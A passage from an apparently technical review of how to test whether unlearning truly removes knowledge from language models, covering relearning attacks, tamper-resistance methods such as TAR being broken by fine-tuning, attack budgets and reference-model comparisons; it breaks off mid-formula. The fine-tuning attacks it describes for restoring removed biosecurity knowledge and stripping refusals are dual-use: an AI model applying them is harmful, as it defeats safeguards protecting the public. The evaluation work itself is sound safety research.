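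They also checked whether RTT can find knowledge that is known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran GradDiff on only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than all birthdays. Accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others, and RTT quickly raised accuracy on the hidden ones to 83%. The test might still fail against a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on T would then do little to recover V. Low accuracy on V after RTT is therefore weaker evidence that the facts were removed than high accuracy is that they were only hidden.

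In later work with the same split, older methods failed and some newer ones resisted relearning better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the original model answered 57.6% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. Training on T raised the RMU model's accuracy from 28.7% to 54.6% and the MLP Breaking model's from 27.3% to 55.8%. Adding CIR and MCU to either method reduced the recovery considerably. The main results don't include the original model's accuracy after the same training, so a reader can't calculate Deeb and Roger's recovery rate from them.

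### Partial and loosely related text

Deeb and Roger's attacker has 628 questions from the forget set. Hu and colleagues studied attackers with less useful material. They ran the Harry Potter test that left out Hermione's name, and another test using TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. In the TOFU test, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten authors. They then trained the copy on material that named one book by each author, and asked it to name the authors' other books.

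The copy produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, and less often as unlearning went on. After 30 steps of unlearning, it succeeded 40% of the time with 30 steps of relearning and 20% of the time with 60. Hu and colleagues also used the same material to train a Phi-1.5 model whose training had never included the authors, and it produced none of the missing titles. The titles the unlearned copy produced must therefore have come from its weights.

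They next gave the copy only public information. For 15 WMDP questions, GPT-4 wrote general paragraphs about the organisms and tools mentioned, and a second pass removed anything that answered the question. Hu and colleagues then asked 70 questions without answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. These are the average grades for Zephyr-7B when the unlearning used LoRA:

| Model | After unlearning | After relearning |
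|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 5.92 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| GradDiff | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 5.08 |

This is weaker evidence than the TOFU result. The grade measures how well a reply addresses the question, so a fluent but wrong answer may still earn points. Hu and colleagues also did not report how a model without the hazardous knowledge would perform after training on the same paragraphs, so the claim that the copy did not simply learn the answers from them depends on GPT-4's filtering. They did run that control in an experiment where they made a model forget passages from the fifth Harry Potter book, then trained a copy on general facts about the characters. The copy started reproducing the passages again. Training on the same facts did not help a model that had never memorised the passages, and its overlap with the real text went from 0.145 to 0.141 on a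 scale from 0 to 1.

A simpler experiment shows that such text works better when its words often appeared beside the words it leaves out in the original training data. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared side by side, made it forget the lists, and then retrained it on text that always stopped at "Anthony". The retrained model followed "Anthony" with "Mark" in every test when the pair had appeared seven times in each list, in 23% of tests when it had appeared three times, and never when it had appeared once.

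The training text must be independent of the tested facts, meaning that an outsider could not work out the tested answers from it. The text and the answers can still be strongly linked inside the model, because that link is itself information that unlearning left in the weights. For the most revealing test, an evaluator should therefore train on facts that often appeared beside the tested ones in the original data but do not imply them.

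Training on text unrelated to the subject can completely fail to restore unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to lower a model's accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions to 24.7%. Training on gibberish left it at 25.1%, while training on general text about the subject raised it to 47.8% when the text was in English and 43.8% when it was in German.

### Shared topic or shared form

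These results suggest that text works better for relearning the closer its topic is to the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similar syntax, meaning the surface form of the sentences, matters more than topic.

Yoon and colleagues began by re-running BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues that had ranked training texts by how close their topic was to the unlearned material and found that the closest texts restored the most. BLUR trained each copy for one pass through its text, so a larger set gave the copy more training steps, and it scored the copy only at the end. When Yoon and colleagues gave every copy the same number of steps and took its best score along the way, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as passages about Harry.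 However, the score measured how many words a reply shared with the original model's reply, so a copy could also raise its score by writing normal sentences again.

Their main experiment separates form from topic more directly. From TOFU, they took questions that ask for the full name of a forgotten author, such as the one born in Kuwait City on a given date. They then built two training sets:

- The same-topic set asks other things about the forgotten authors, such as their genre or awards. Many of its questions even contain the authors' names.
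- The same-form set asks for the full names of different authors, whom the model was never meant to forget.

They measured the similarity of two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ as

$$1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of a sentence. On average, the same-form set scored 0.45 against the tested questions and the same-topic set 0.23.

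In one series of runs, training on the same-form set brought back 20% of the names after 11 steps and 80% after 23. Training on the same-topic set brought back none in 47 steps. A model trained without the forgotten authors could not name them after training on either set, so the sets did not leak the answers. With only ten forgotten authors, each percentage is based on very few names, but the same-form set also did better across three unlearning methods and in a second model.

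Yoon and colleagues trace the result to the repetitive wording of the forget set. Its answers tend to open with the same phrase, "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the loss on those words more than on the names. Given this opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Training on the same-form set restores the opening, and the model then completes it with the name. When the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the forget questions in varied ways before unlearning, the same attack recovered no names from models unlearned for at least 50 steps.

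This experiment doesn't fully separate form from topic, because a question with the same form also asks for the same kind of fact. The copy may be relearning the task of naming authors as much as a sentence pattern. A second experiment has a similar weakness. Yoon and colleagues took a biochemistry passage from the forget set, replaced its key terms with words like "caravans" and "kayaks", and trained the copy on the result. The copy recovered almost all the forgotten information in about 24 steps. But the altered passage still contains the enzyme's name and some of the scientific vocabulary, so it is still partly on topic.

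Other results show that the adversary's training text doesn't have to match the form of the forget set. In Hu and colleagues' test, German text about the subject worked nearly as well as English. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts written as plain sentences, then recovered them by training on multiple-choice questions. Form probably matters most when the forget set is repetitive, as TOFU is, and the attack is short.

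Failure to recover knowledge by training on one style of text is weak evidence that the model has lost it. The style that matters is that of the unlearning data, which may not resemble the test questions. In the biochemistry experiment, nonsense questions modelled on the test restored less than the altered passage did. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, that relearning tended to need fewer examples when its format matched that of the unlearning data. A good test therefore presents the separate facts both as questions and in the style of the unlearning text, and adds a run on text of the same form about another subject. Every version should get the same number of training steps.

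### Could the separate facts leak the answers?

Training a model on some facts may improve its answers about others, even when the facts look independent. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, ten for each, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about these authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. The invented biographies, or the way the questions were written, must contain regularities that carry over from one question to another. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would wrongly attribute it to incomplete unlearning.

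Deeb and Roger found a related problem in their own data. An early version of Random Birthdays listed a few names more than once, with different birth years, and RTT recovered the birthdays after unlearning. After they replaced the duplicates, RTT could no longer recover most of the birthdays after GradDiff or RIA, which reversed the conclusion about both methods.

The control is to take a model that never saw any of the facts, train it on T and test it on V. Its accuracy should stay near chance unless T leaks information about V. Deeb and Roger report this control only for the invented birthdays. For facts from pre-training, a suitable reference model is rarely available, so the evaluator has to rely on filtering and on splitting the data by person, event or source document. Training the original model on T is a poor substitute because it already knows most of V, so a leak could raise its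 accuracy only slightly.

A very small training set also limits how much can leak. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues (2024) in which training an RMU model on five examples from the retain set raised its score on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. The model answered about 410 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, and five examples could hardly have taught it so many facts.

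### Could training teach the answer format?

However, unlearning may leave a model unable to pick a letter sensibly on multiple-choice questions, and practice on five examples may be enough to repair that. The facts behind its correct answers still had to come from the weights, so this kind of recovery is evidence that unlearning suppressed the facts rather than removed them. It does not show that the subject of the training text brought them back.

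The evaluator can train another copy on questions in the same format about an unrelated subject. If that copy recovers just as much as the first, the unlearning had mainly disrupted the model's ability to answer in that format. The evaluator can also check this quickly, without training, by supplying the opening of the answer, as Yoon and colleagues did.

The more serious risk is that the copy learns to exploit how the questions were written. If the correct option is usually the longest, a model without the facts can learn to pick the longest option and beat chance. The reference model would reveal this, as Phi-1.5 may have done in Feng and colleagues' experiment. When no such model exists, the evaluator can test the copy on the answer options alone. Accuracy well above chance would suggest that the options contain clues to the answer.

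A test in a second format is also useful because recovery can differ greatly between formats. Hu and colleagues relearned an RMU version of Zephyr-7B and tested it both ways:

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Grade for written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After relearning | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| Relearning after resetting a layer | 40.3% | 4.84 |

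Ordinary relearning restored most of the multiple-choice accuracy, but the written answers mostly remained strings of repeated tokens. Before training the model for the last row, the researchers zeroed the layer that RMU had corrupted. The written answers then improved greatly, so their earlier failure did not mean the knowledge was gone.

### Could training restore general subject ability?

The copy can answer some questions by reasoning. If it has regained general knowledge of biology, it may eliminate two of four options and guess between the others, even if it hasn't relearned the fact being tested. Unlearning also often damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and training on any text from the field may repair representations that many facts in that field share.

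Deeb and Roger's recovery rate controls for only part of this, because the original model never lost its knowledge of the subject and so has nothing to repair. The evaluator should therefore also score the copy on questions from the same field that are outside the forget set. If those scores stay flat while accuracy on V rises, general repair probably doesn't explain the gain. If both rise, the result is ambiguous for any question that someone who knows the field could work out.

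The test works better on facts that reasoning can't supply, such as dates. Splitting the questions by subject also helps. In the MMLU dataset, T and V cover different groups of subjects, so the training questions teach little about the subjects being tested. Skills like programming can't be split this way, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, because practice on some tasks improves performance on others. For a skill, the evaluator has to compare how fast the unlearned copy and a reference model improve.

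### Four choices of training text

| Training text | Question it answers | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The whole forget set | How easily can someone who has the material restore the ability? | Mistaking new learning for recovery |
| A part of the forget set | Can someone with a sample of the material get the rest? | Overlooking passages in the sample that state or imply the tested answers |
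| Separate facts from the same field | Do the weights still hold the tested facts? | Missing a subtle leak, or treating a low score as proof of removal |
| Unrelated text | Can ordinary fine-tuning undo the unlearning by accident? | Treating a lack of recovery as proof of removal |

The best test of a claim of removal trains the copy on facts separate from those it is tested on, because a rise in accuracy then has the fewest explanations other than surviving knowledge. Passing after training on unrelated text isn't enough on its own to support the claim. Hu and colleagues' gradient-ascent model would have passed after training on gibberish, but training on general text about the subject nearly doubled its accuracy. Training on the whole forget set is the right way to estimate what a well-supplied attacker would gain, because that attacker doesn't care whether the copy remembers the material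 or learns it again.

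## Making the test adversary strong enough

An evaluator who has chosen good training text can still get a misleading result by training the copy too weakly. One successful attack is enough to show that unlearning failed, and further attacks can't change that result. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes a method called K-FADE and tests it alongside older ones. After 200 training steps in batches of eight texts, nearly all of the biosecurity accuracy on WMDP returned, and none of the methods withstood the attack.

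Passing a relearning test shows only that one attack failed. K-FADE resisted relearning better than the other methods when the fine-tuning text was Wikipedia articles, so an evaluator who tested only with those articles could have reported progress. But training on documents related to the forget set still brought the knowledge back.

### How the settings change the result

A learning rate that is too low barely changes the copy in the time allowed, and one that is too high ruins the copy before it can relearn anything. The right rate also depends on the optimiser. The number of texts the copy processes is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size. The copy processed 1,600 texts in the K-FADE attack, while a 1,000-step attack in batches of 64, like some in the TAR tests, processes 64,000.

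These settings also interact. Suppose an evaluator tries three learning rates on copies of the same unlearned model. These invented numbers show accuracy on the forget questions in percent:

| Learning rate | 40 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 31 | 46 |
| Medium | 33 | 42 | 44 |
| High | 38 | 36 | 30 |
| Highest of the three | 38 | 42 | 46 |

At the high rate, the copy relearns quickly and then deteriorates. An evaluator who used only that rate and scored the copy at the end would report 30%, although an attacker with the same 500 steps could reach 46%. Each of the three lengths has a different strongest rate.

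Published results depend on attack length in a similar way. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) attacked models for 40 steps and for 500. Sharpness-aware minimisation and RepNoise, which pushes activations on unwanted text towards random noise, are both meant to resist relearning, but they lost much of their effect under the stronger attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) limited its fine-tuning attacks to 16 steps and 128 examples. That was enough to recover more than 30 points of WMDP accuracy for every method that had preserved general ability. A single step on a batch of 64 recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods tested. TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. Longer attacks on a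 TAR model have given a very different result.

The seed can decide the outcome even when every other setting stays the same. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ in any one run, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each run of the attack has a $p = 0.2$ chance of breaking the safeguard, an evaluator who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing the safeguard hold, but an attacker who runs it five times has a 67% chance of breaking it.

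### Adversaries that helped build the method

The adversary used in training can't also be used to test the unlearning, because the developer trained the main model to defeat it. If this adversary fails to relearn the knowledge, the main model may have lost it, or the weights may only have moved to a point from which the adversary's settings train badly. The opposing loss can be equally low in both cases.

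A fixed test has the same weakness once a developer uses it to choose settings. In the MUDMAN experiments, Sondej and colleagues chose settings by how well the unlearning withstood one relearning stage, which used plain SGD at a single learning rate. This search favors methods with settings that happen to interfere with that stage, so another attack could change the methods' ranking as well as their scores.

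Luck can add to the effect. Suppose 300 combinations of settings are equally good, but their scores vary by chance, with a roughly normal spread and a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will on average be almost 6 points too high. Sondej and colleagues avoided most of this error by averaging over the last 60 accepted trials instead of reporting the best one. Averaging doesn't correct for the fit to the relearning stage, because all 60 trials went through that stage.

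The developer should hold back some attacks from development. These should differ in kind from the development attacks, for example in optimiser, training text or training length. An attack with only a slightly different learning rate is effectively one the developer has already seen. The developer runs the held-back attacks once, after finalising the method. If one of them succeeds and the developer repairs the method in response, that attack has become a development attack, and the repaired version must be tested against a new one.

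Tamirisa and colleagues describe this happening with TAR. They settled on many of their test adversaries early, but added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions of the method. This was a sensible way to improve TAR, but it meant that the finished model's resistance to those attacks was no longer independent evidence. Che and colleagues were stricter in part of their study, where they used a private attack contributed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the authors affiliated with the institute had access to the attack.

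### How TAR's claim changed

In the September 2024 version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR had resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps in tests against 28 adversaries. They wrote in the abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and they called tamper resistance tractable. In the February 2025 version, they replaced "thousands" with "hundreds" and wrote only that progress is possible.

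Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had meanwhile re-tested the biosecurity model that TAR's developers released. Their preprint appeared in December 2024, between the two versions. They kept to fine-tuning attacks of 1,000 steps, well inside the budget that TAR was supposed to withstand, and changed one part of the evaluation after another:

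| Change | Result on WMDP's biosecurity questions |
|---|---|
| Five random seeds for each of three original attacks | The best run of each attack exceeded 60% |
| A widely used training program in place of TAR's own | Attacks were generally more stable and more successful |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Most of the accuracy returned consistently |
| The same new schedule, with text from the retain set | Much of the accuracy returned |

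The model scored about 25% before these attacks, and the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 70%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three original attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues found that all three figures lay within the range of their own five runs. The published numbers were therefore real, but each came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs.

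The retain set was supposed to contain none of the unlearned knowledge, so the accuracy recovered by training on it must have come mostly from knowledge still in the weights. Scoring was another source of error. Before any further training, the first released TAR model scored near chance in the standard question format but above 45% in a different one. The second release didn't have this weakness, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

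Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks failed. In two of the original attacks, the gradients became extremely large in the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting oversized updates damaged the copy. When training stayed stable, the loss fell smoothly and the knowledge came back. TAR may therefore protect a model largely by making training unstable at the start of an attack. If so, the 16-step attacks of Che and colleagues covered little more than the period when TAR is strongest, which would help explain why their TAR model did so well.

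Tamirisa and colleagues averaged the results of their tests, which partly hid how well the strongest attacks worked. Of the 28 adversaries for biosecurity, 20 used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA. The TAR paper reported that the LoRA attacks largely broke the safeguard, but they had little effect on the average. If 26 attacks leave a model at 30% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 32.5%, even though an attacker would use one of the two that work.

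RepNoise had the same problem as TAR. Its developers had tested it as a way to keep a model refusing harmful requests. Qi and colleagues repeated that evaluation with shuffled training data, and at two of the three learning rates, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended one. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues that found the same gap across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers put the best result at several hundred.

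Qi and colleagues concluded that the two safeguards could not yet durably protect a published model from attackers who adapt to them. They acknowledged that such methods may make attacks harder and that developers may be able to improve them. They advised specifying which modifications a defence is meant to withstand and testing it with attacks designed for that defence. A fixed set of held-back adversaries is therefore enough to compare methods fairly, but a claim about security also requires testing by someone who has studied the method and is trying to break it.

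### Three ways to set the budget

The simplest policy is to give every model the same short attack. The K-FADE tests in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* did this, with 200 steps at one learning rate throughout, and so did the relearning test on the TRIAGE checkpoints described earlier. Such a test takes little compute and treats all methods alike, but it can only rank them against attacks of that strength, not show how much an attacker could recover. The ranking may also change with longer training, as it might have for methods A and B in the earlier example.

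Lee and colleagues ran several attacks on each model and reported the strongest. For small models trained to handle two languages or simple arithmetic, they varied the learning rate and took the worst result for the defender at each number of steps, as in the last row of the invented table above. For WMDP, they used seven attack scenarios that differed in data mixture, question format, learning rate and changes to the model. Comparing methods by their worst results is fair because an attacker can choose a different attack for each model.

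This policy protects only against weaknesses that the chosen attacks can expose. Lee and colleagues also averaged their WMDP curves over four seeds before marking the strongest attack. An attack that works in one run out of four could look weak in that average, and the results on TAR show that this can matter. Reporting the highest run as well as the average would reveal such an attack.

Hossain and colleagues go further and search for strong settings separately for every pair of model and attack. Their benchmark, TamperBench, covers 21 open models and nine attacks. An automated search runs 40 trials per pair, or 7,560 in total. For each pair, they report the most harmful result among the trials that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, by at most 10% of its starting value.

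The limit on lost ability keeps the search from rewarding attacks that wreck the model. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, some models complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make their answers useful. Choosing the limit is a matter of judgement, and raising it from 10% to 20% increased the measured harmfulness. An evaluator can avoid relying on one value by publishing the strongest result under each of several limits.

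Sampling error affects the limit too. The limit allows a model that starts at 40% on MMLU-Pro to fall to 36%, but TamperBench measures accuracy on only 560 questions, which gives a 40% score a standard error of about 2 points. Chance can therefore decide whether a trial near the limit counts. The best result from 40 noisy trials is also likely to be partly luck, so the evaluator should repeat the winning attack with new seeds and give the control the same number of trials.

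TamperBench's main score, StrongREJECT, grades from 0 to 1 how fully a model complies with harmful requests. The most damaging attack on each of the 21 models pushed that score above 0.74, even though five of them had added defences, including TAR. These results show that refusals are easy to remove, but they don't directly measure unlearning, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. An unlearning evaluator can reuse TamperBench's search procedure and replace StrongREJECT with accuracy on the forget questions.

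| Policy | Example | What the result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed attack | The K-FADE tests | A ranking at that strength | The attack may suit some methods better than others |
| Several attacks, strongest reported | Lee and colleagues | A worst case among the chosen attacks | The set may miss a strong attack |
| A search for each model and attack, with a limit on lost ability | Hossain and colleagues | A worst case after a known amount of searching | High cost, and some luck in the best trial |

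A developer can use the first policy for daily work and save the third for the model it plans to release. The second is a reasonable minimum for an outside evaluator with limited computing power, as long as the attacks differ in more than their learning rate.

### Predicting attacks nobody has tried

Attackers may try something the evaluator didn't, however thorough the search. Che and colleagues tested whether attacks that alter a model can reveal how well it would resist unfamiliar prompts. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints for each, and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They then ran five prompt-based attacks and six tampering attacks, three of which were forms of fine-tuning.

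The table shows each method's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, in percent, at the checkpoint that best combined unlearning with general ability. MT-Bench measures the quality of written answers on a scale with a maximum of 10.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
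| Circuit Breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Circuit Breakers and TAR look equally secure under the prompt attacks but differ by 30 points under the tampering attacks. However, TAR's low MT-Bench score shows that it had lost most of its ability to write useful answers.

Each of the 65 models was fine-tuned in two ways, once with LoRA and once by training all the weights. The stronger of these two attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 models, and at least as much as the UK AI Security Institute's private attack on 60. A fine-tuning test therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can extract, even for a model whose weights stay private, but the five exceptions mean this is not guaranteed.

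Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text was a weaker attack, so it gave a less cautious estimate. It could still help with forecasting, because its success correlated with that of the prompt attacks, including the private one. Forecasts were best when they combined several kinds of attack. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst prompt-based result, their predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when tampering attacks were included.

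Three underlying dimensions accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses. A small but varied set of attacks may therefore be enough to test for many of these weaknesses. However, the two strong fine-tuning attacks behaved differently from the rest and also differed considerably from each other, so an evaluator can't assume that results from one apply to the other.

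This evidence is limited because all the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, checkpoints from the same training run are not independent cases, and the unseen attacks were prompts. The study gives good reason to think that a strong fine-tuning test covers most prompt attacks. It doesn't show that one fine-tuning test covers fine-tuning attacks with other settings, and in the re-evaluation of TAR, one clearly did not.

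### Stating the result as a bound

The most useful form for a result is "no recovery above $x$ within budget $y$". Let $A$ be the set of runs that the evaluator carried out, and let $R(a)$ be the highest accuracy that the copy reached at any scoring step of run $a$ while it stayed within the limit on lost ability. Then

$$x = \max_{a \in A} R(a)$$

The evaluator has tried only some of the attacks that the budget allows, so the best possible attack may exceed $x$. The statement is well supported for the runs in $A$, but it is a weaker inference about the other attacks in $y$. More runs, and more varied ones, make it more convincing.

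A complete statement for an invented model might read: "In 120 runs, no copy exceeded 34% on 1,273 biosecurity questions within 1,000 training steps at batch size 32. The model scored 70% on the same questions before unlearning. The runs covered every combination of three training texts, four learning rates, two optimisers and five seeds. We counted a copy's score only while it kept at least 90% of the unlearned model's MMLU-Pro accuracy." Readers can tell from this which attacks the evaluator left out, which they couldn't do from "The model resists fine-tuning."

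The number of seeds limits what the evaluator can say about each setting. If an attack fails in all of $n$ independent runs, the highest success probability still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a setting fails in five out of five runs, its success probability could still be as high as 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 runs, all of them failures. Running every setting 60 times would take too much compute, so the evaluator can use the extra runs on the few settings that came closest to succeeding.

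Developers should base the budget on the attacker they are worried about. Testing against someone with one rented processor and a few hundred documents requires a different $y$ from testing against a well-funded laboratory. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the computing power used for pre-training, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. For attackers with less computing power, it makes sense to test with an attack somewhat stronger than the one expected. Che and colleagues compare this to designing buildings to carry several times their intended load.

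Attackers can also recover knowledge without fine-tuning, so a bound from relearning tests applies only to fine-tuning attacks. Such a restricted claim is still useful. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that it can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The September 2024 claim for TAR also named a number of steps, so Qi and colleagues could show that the claim was too high with attacks of only 1,000 steps.

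## Comparing with a model that never saw the material

Any capable model will learn the forgotten material if given enough text and training steps, even if it was never trained on it, so successful removal should not require zero recovery. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers retrained from scratch without one class of pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the retrained models scored 0% on the missing class. One relearning attack then raised accuracy on that class to as much as 89.4%, and another to as much as 39.8%. All of this gain was new learning, because the retrained models had never seen the class.

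A fairer standard is to compare the unlearned model with a reference model trained without the forget data, giving both the same relearning budget. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) states this criterion formally, requiring that after the same fine-tuning, an unlearned model be no more accurate on the forget set than a model retrained without it. If the unlearned copy learns faster than the reference, something remained in its weights. Otherwise, the evaluator has found no trace of earlier knowledge within that budget.

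### Excess recovery

Suppose three models get the same relearning run and then answer four-option questions. These invented scores are percentages:

| Model | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 60 |
| Unlearned | 25 | 52 |
| Reference | 25 | 35 |

The unlearned copy gained 27 points, but the reference gained 10 points from the same text without any earlier knowledge. The remaining 17 points are the excess. Let $A_O$, $A_U$ and $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the accuracies of the original, unlearned and reference models after relearning. The excess recovery is

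$$\frac{A_U - A_{\mathrm{ref}}}{A_O - A_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \frac{52-35}{60-35} = \frac{17}{25} = 68\%$$

A value of 0% means the unlearned model did no better than one that never saw the material, and 100% means it did as well as it would have without unlearning.

The result depends on the training budget. With enough training, all three models may reach the same accuracy, and the excess disappears even if the unlearned copy got there much sooner. The evaluator should therefore compare the full curves of accuracy against training steps. If the reference needs 400 steps to reach 52% and the unlearned copy needs 100, an attacker needs 300 fewer steps because of the surviving knowledge.

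The ratio is also sensitive to the reference's score. If the reference had reached 40% instead of 35%, the excess recovery would be 60%, and at 30% it would be 73%. The reference needs as many seeds as the unlearned model, because a lucky or unlucky run of either model changes the result.

The forget set has to test something that the reference model can't already do. Siddiqui and colleagues used image classifiers small enough to retrain, and made them forget 500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training pictures of airplanes. When the forgotten pictures were typical airplanes, the retrained model classified nearly all of them correctly without having seen them, so the comparison was uninformative. They then chose odd-looking airplanes, on which the retrained model scored just under 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone barely changed the retrained model's score, but raised several unlearned models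 from around 50% to nearly 100%. The extra accuracy must have come from the forgotten pictures' lasting influence on the weights.

A reference model can also score well above zero before any relearning. In one test in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), the retrained image classifier scored 56.0% on the forgotten pictures, close to its 57.6% on ordinary test pictures. An unlearned model that scored 10% on the forgotten pictures would have learned to get them wrong rather than forgotten them more thoroughly.

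### When the reference is a poor match

Ideally, the reference differs from the original model only in never having seen the material. A smaller model usually learns less from the same text. If a small reference reaches 30% when a full-sized one would have reached 40%, the excess recovery in the example appears to be 73% instead of 60%. A larger or better-trained reference causes the opposite error, and the test can miss knowledge that survived.

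Removing data also reduces how much training the reference gets, unless the developer replaces what was removed. In Lee and colleagues' language experiments, the original model trained on about 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, while the reference trained on about 1 billion tokens of English only. Having half as much training could have slowed the reference's learning of Korean. In their arithmetic experiments, they replaced the multiplication and division problems in the reference's data with English text, so both models trained on about 100 million tokens. The main findings were similar in both settings, so the difference in the amount of training doesn't seem to explain them.

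General ability matters because the copy has to understand the relearning text and the test questions. An evaluator can compare the models on MMLU and on subjects close to the forget set, but equal scores do not guarantee equal ability to learn. A more direct check is to train both models on an unrelated subject that neither knows. If the reference learns that subject more slowly too, its slower progress on the forget set is probably due in part to a general weakness.

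The same check helps when the unlearned model learns more slowly than the reference. The unlearned model can't contain less knowledge of the material than a model that was never trained on it, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the delay. Unlearning may have damaged the weights so that the model learns everything slowly. Or it may have left the knowledge in place but made training on that subject unstable or ineffective, as TAR seems to do in the first steps of an attack. If the model also learns the unrelated subject slowly, general damage is the more likely cause.

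*Source-Free Class Relearning* reports such a case on CIFAR-10. Under the first of its two attacks, models unlearned with the SCRUB method reached at most 65.3% accuracy on the forgotten class, compared with 89.4% for the retrained models. Their accuracy on the other classes was 97.1%, close to the retrained models' 97.8%, so broad damage is not an obvious explanation for the gap. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget data away from the original ones, and the attack may have had to undo that before the model could relearn the class.

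A developer can also make slow relearning the goal of unlearning, as *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* does. This may be a useful defence, but relearning speed is then much weaker evidence that the material was removed, as is true of any test used to develop the method it evaluates.

### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues used reference models to test whether an unlearned model with perfect outputs would also resist relearning. They fine-tuned the original English and Korean model, which had about 100 million weights, to imitate the English-only reference on text in both languages. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, until it was close to zero. The original model's outputs then closely matched those of a model that had never learned Korean.

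They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. The imitator learned much faster than the reference. In the arithmetic experiments, which used models of about 300 million weights, it also relearned multiplication and division much faster. Relearning speed distinguished the imitator from the reference, which tests of their answers could hardly have done.

The same imitation had a different effect on a model that started from random weights, which relearned about as slowly as the reference because it had copied the reference's behaviour without inheriting the original's weights. Training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. A developer who needs unlearning normally has no reference to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues tried distilling an ordinary unlearned model into a student with random weights.

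This worked with GradDiff, entropy maximisation and RMU as the unlearning method. The students resisted relearning much more than their teachers did, and some learned the material almost as slowly as the reference. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was already poor. It answered only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems correctly, compared with 80% for the entropy-trained teacher, and it solved more of the problems it was meant to forget. Distillation passes on what the teacher can still do, so it can't make up for weak unlearning.

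Training a student from random weights takes about as much computation as pre-training. Lee and colleagues reduced this with UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which has three steps:

1. Unlearn the original model with an existing method.
2. Copy the result and damage the copy's weights by shrinking them and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged unlearned model.

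If $\theta_u$ stands for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random noise, the damaged copy starts at

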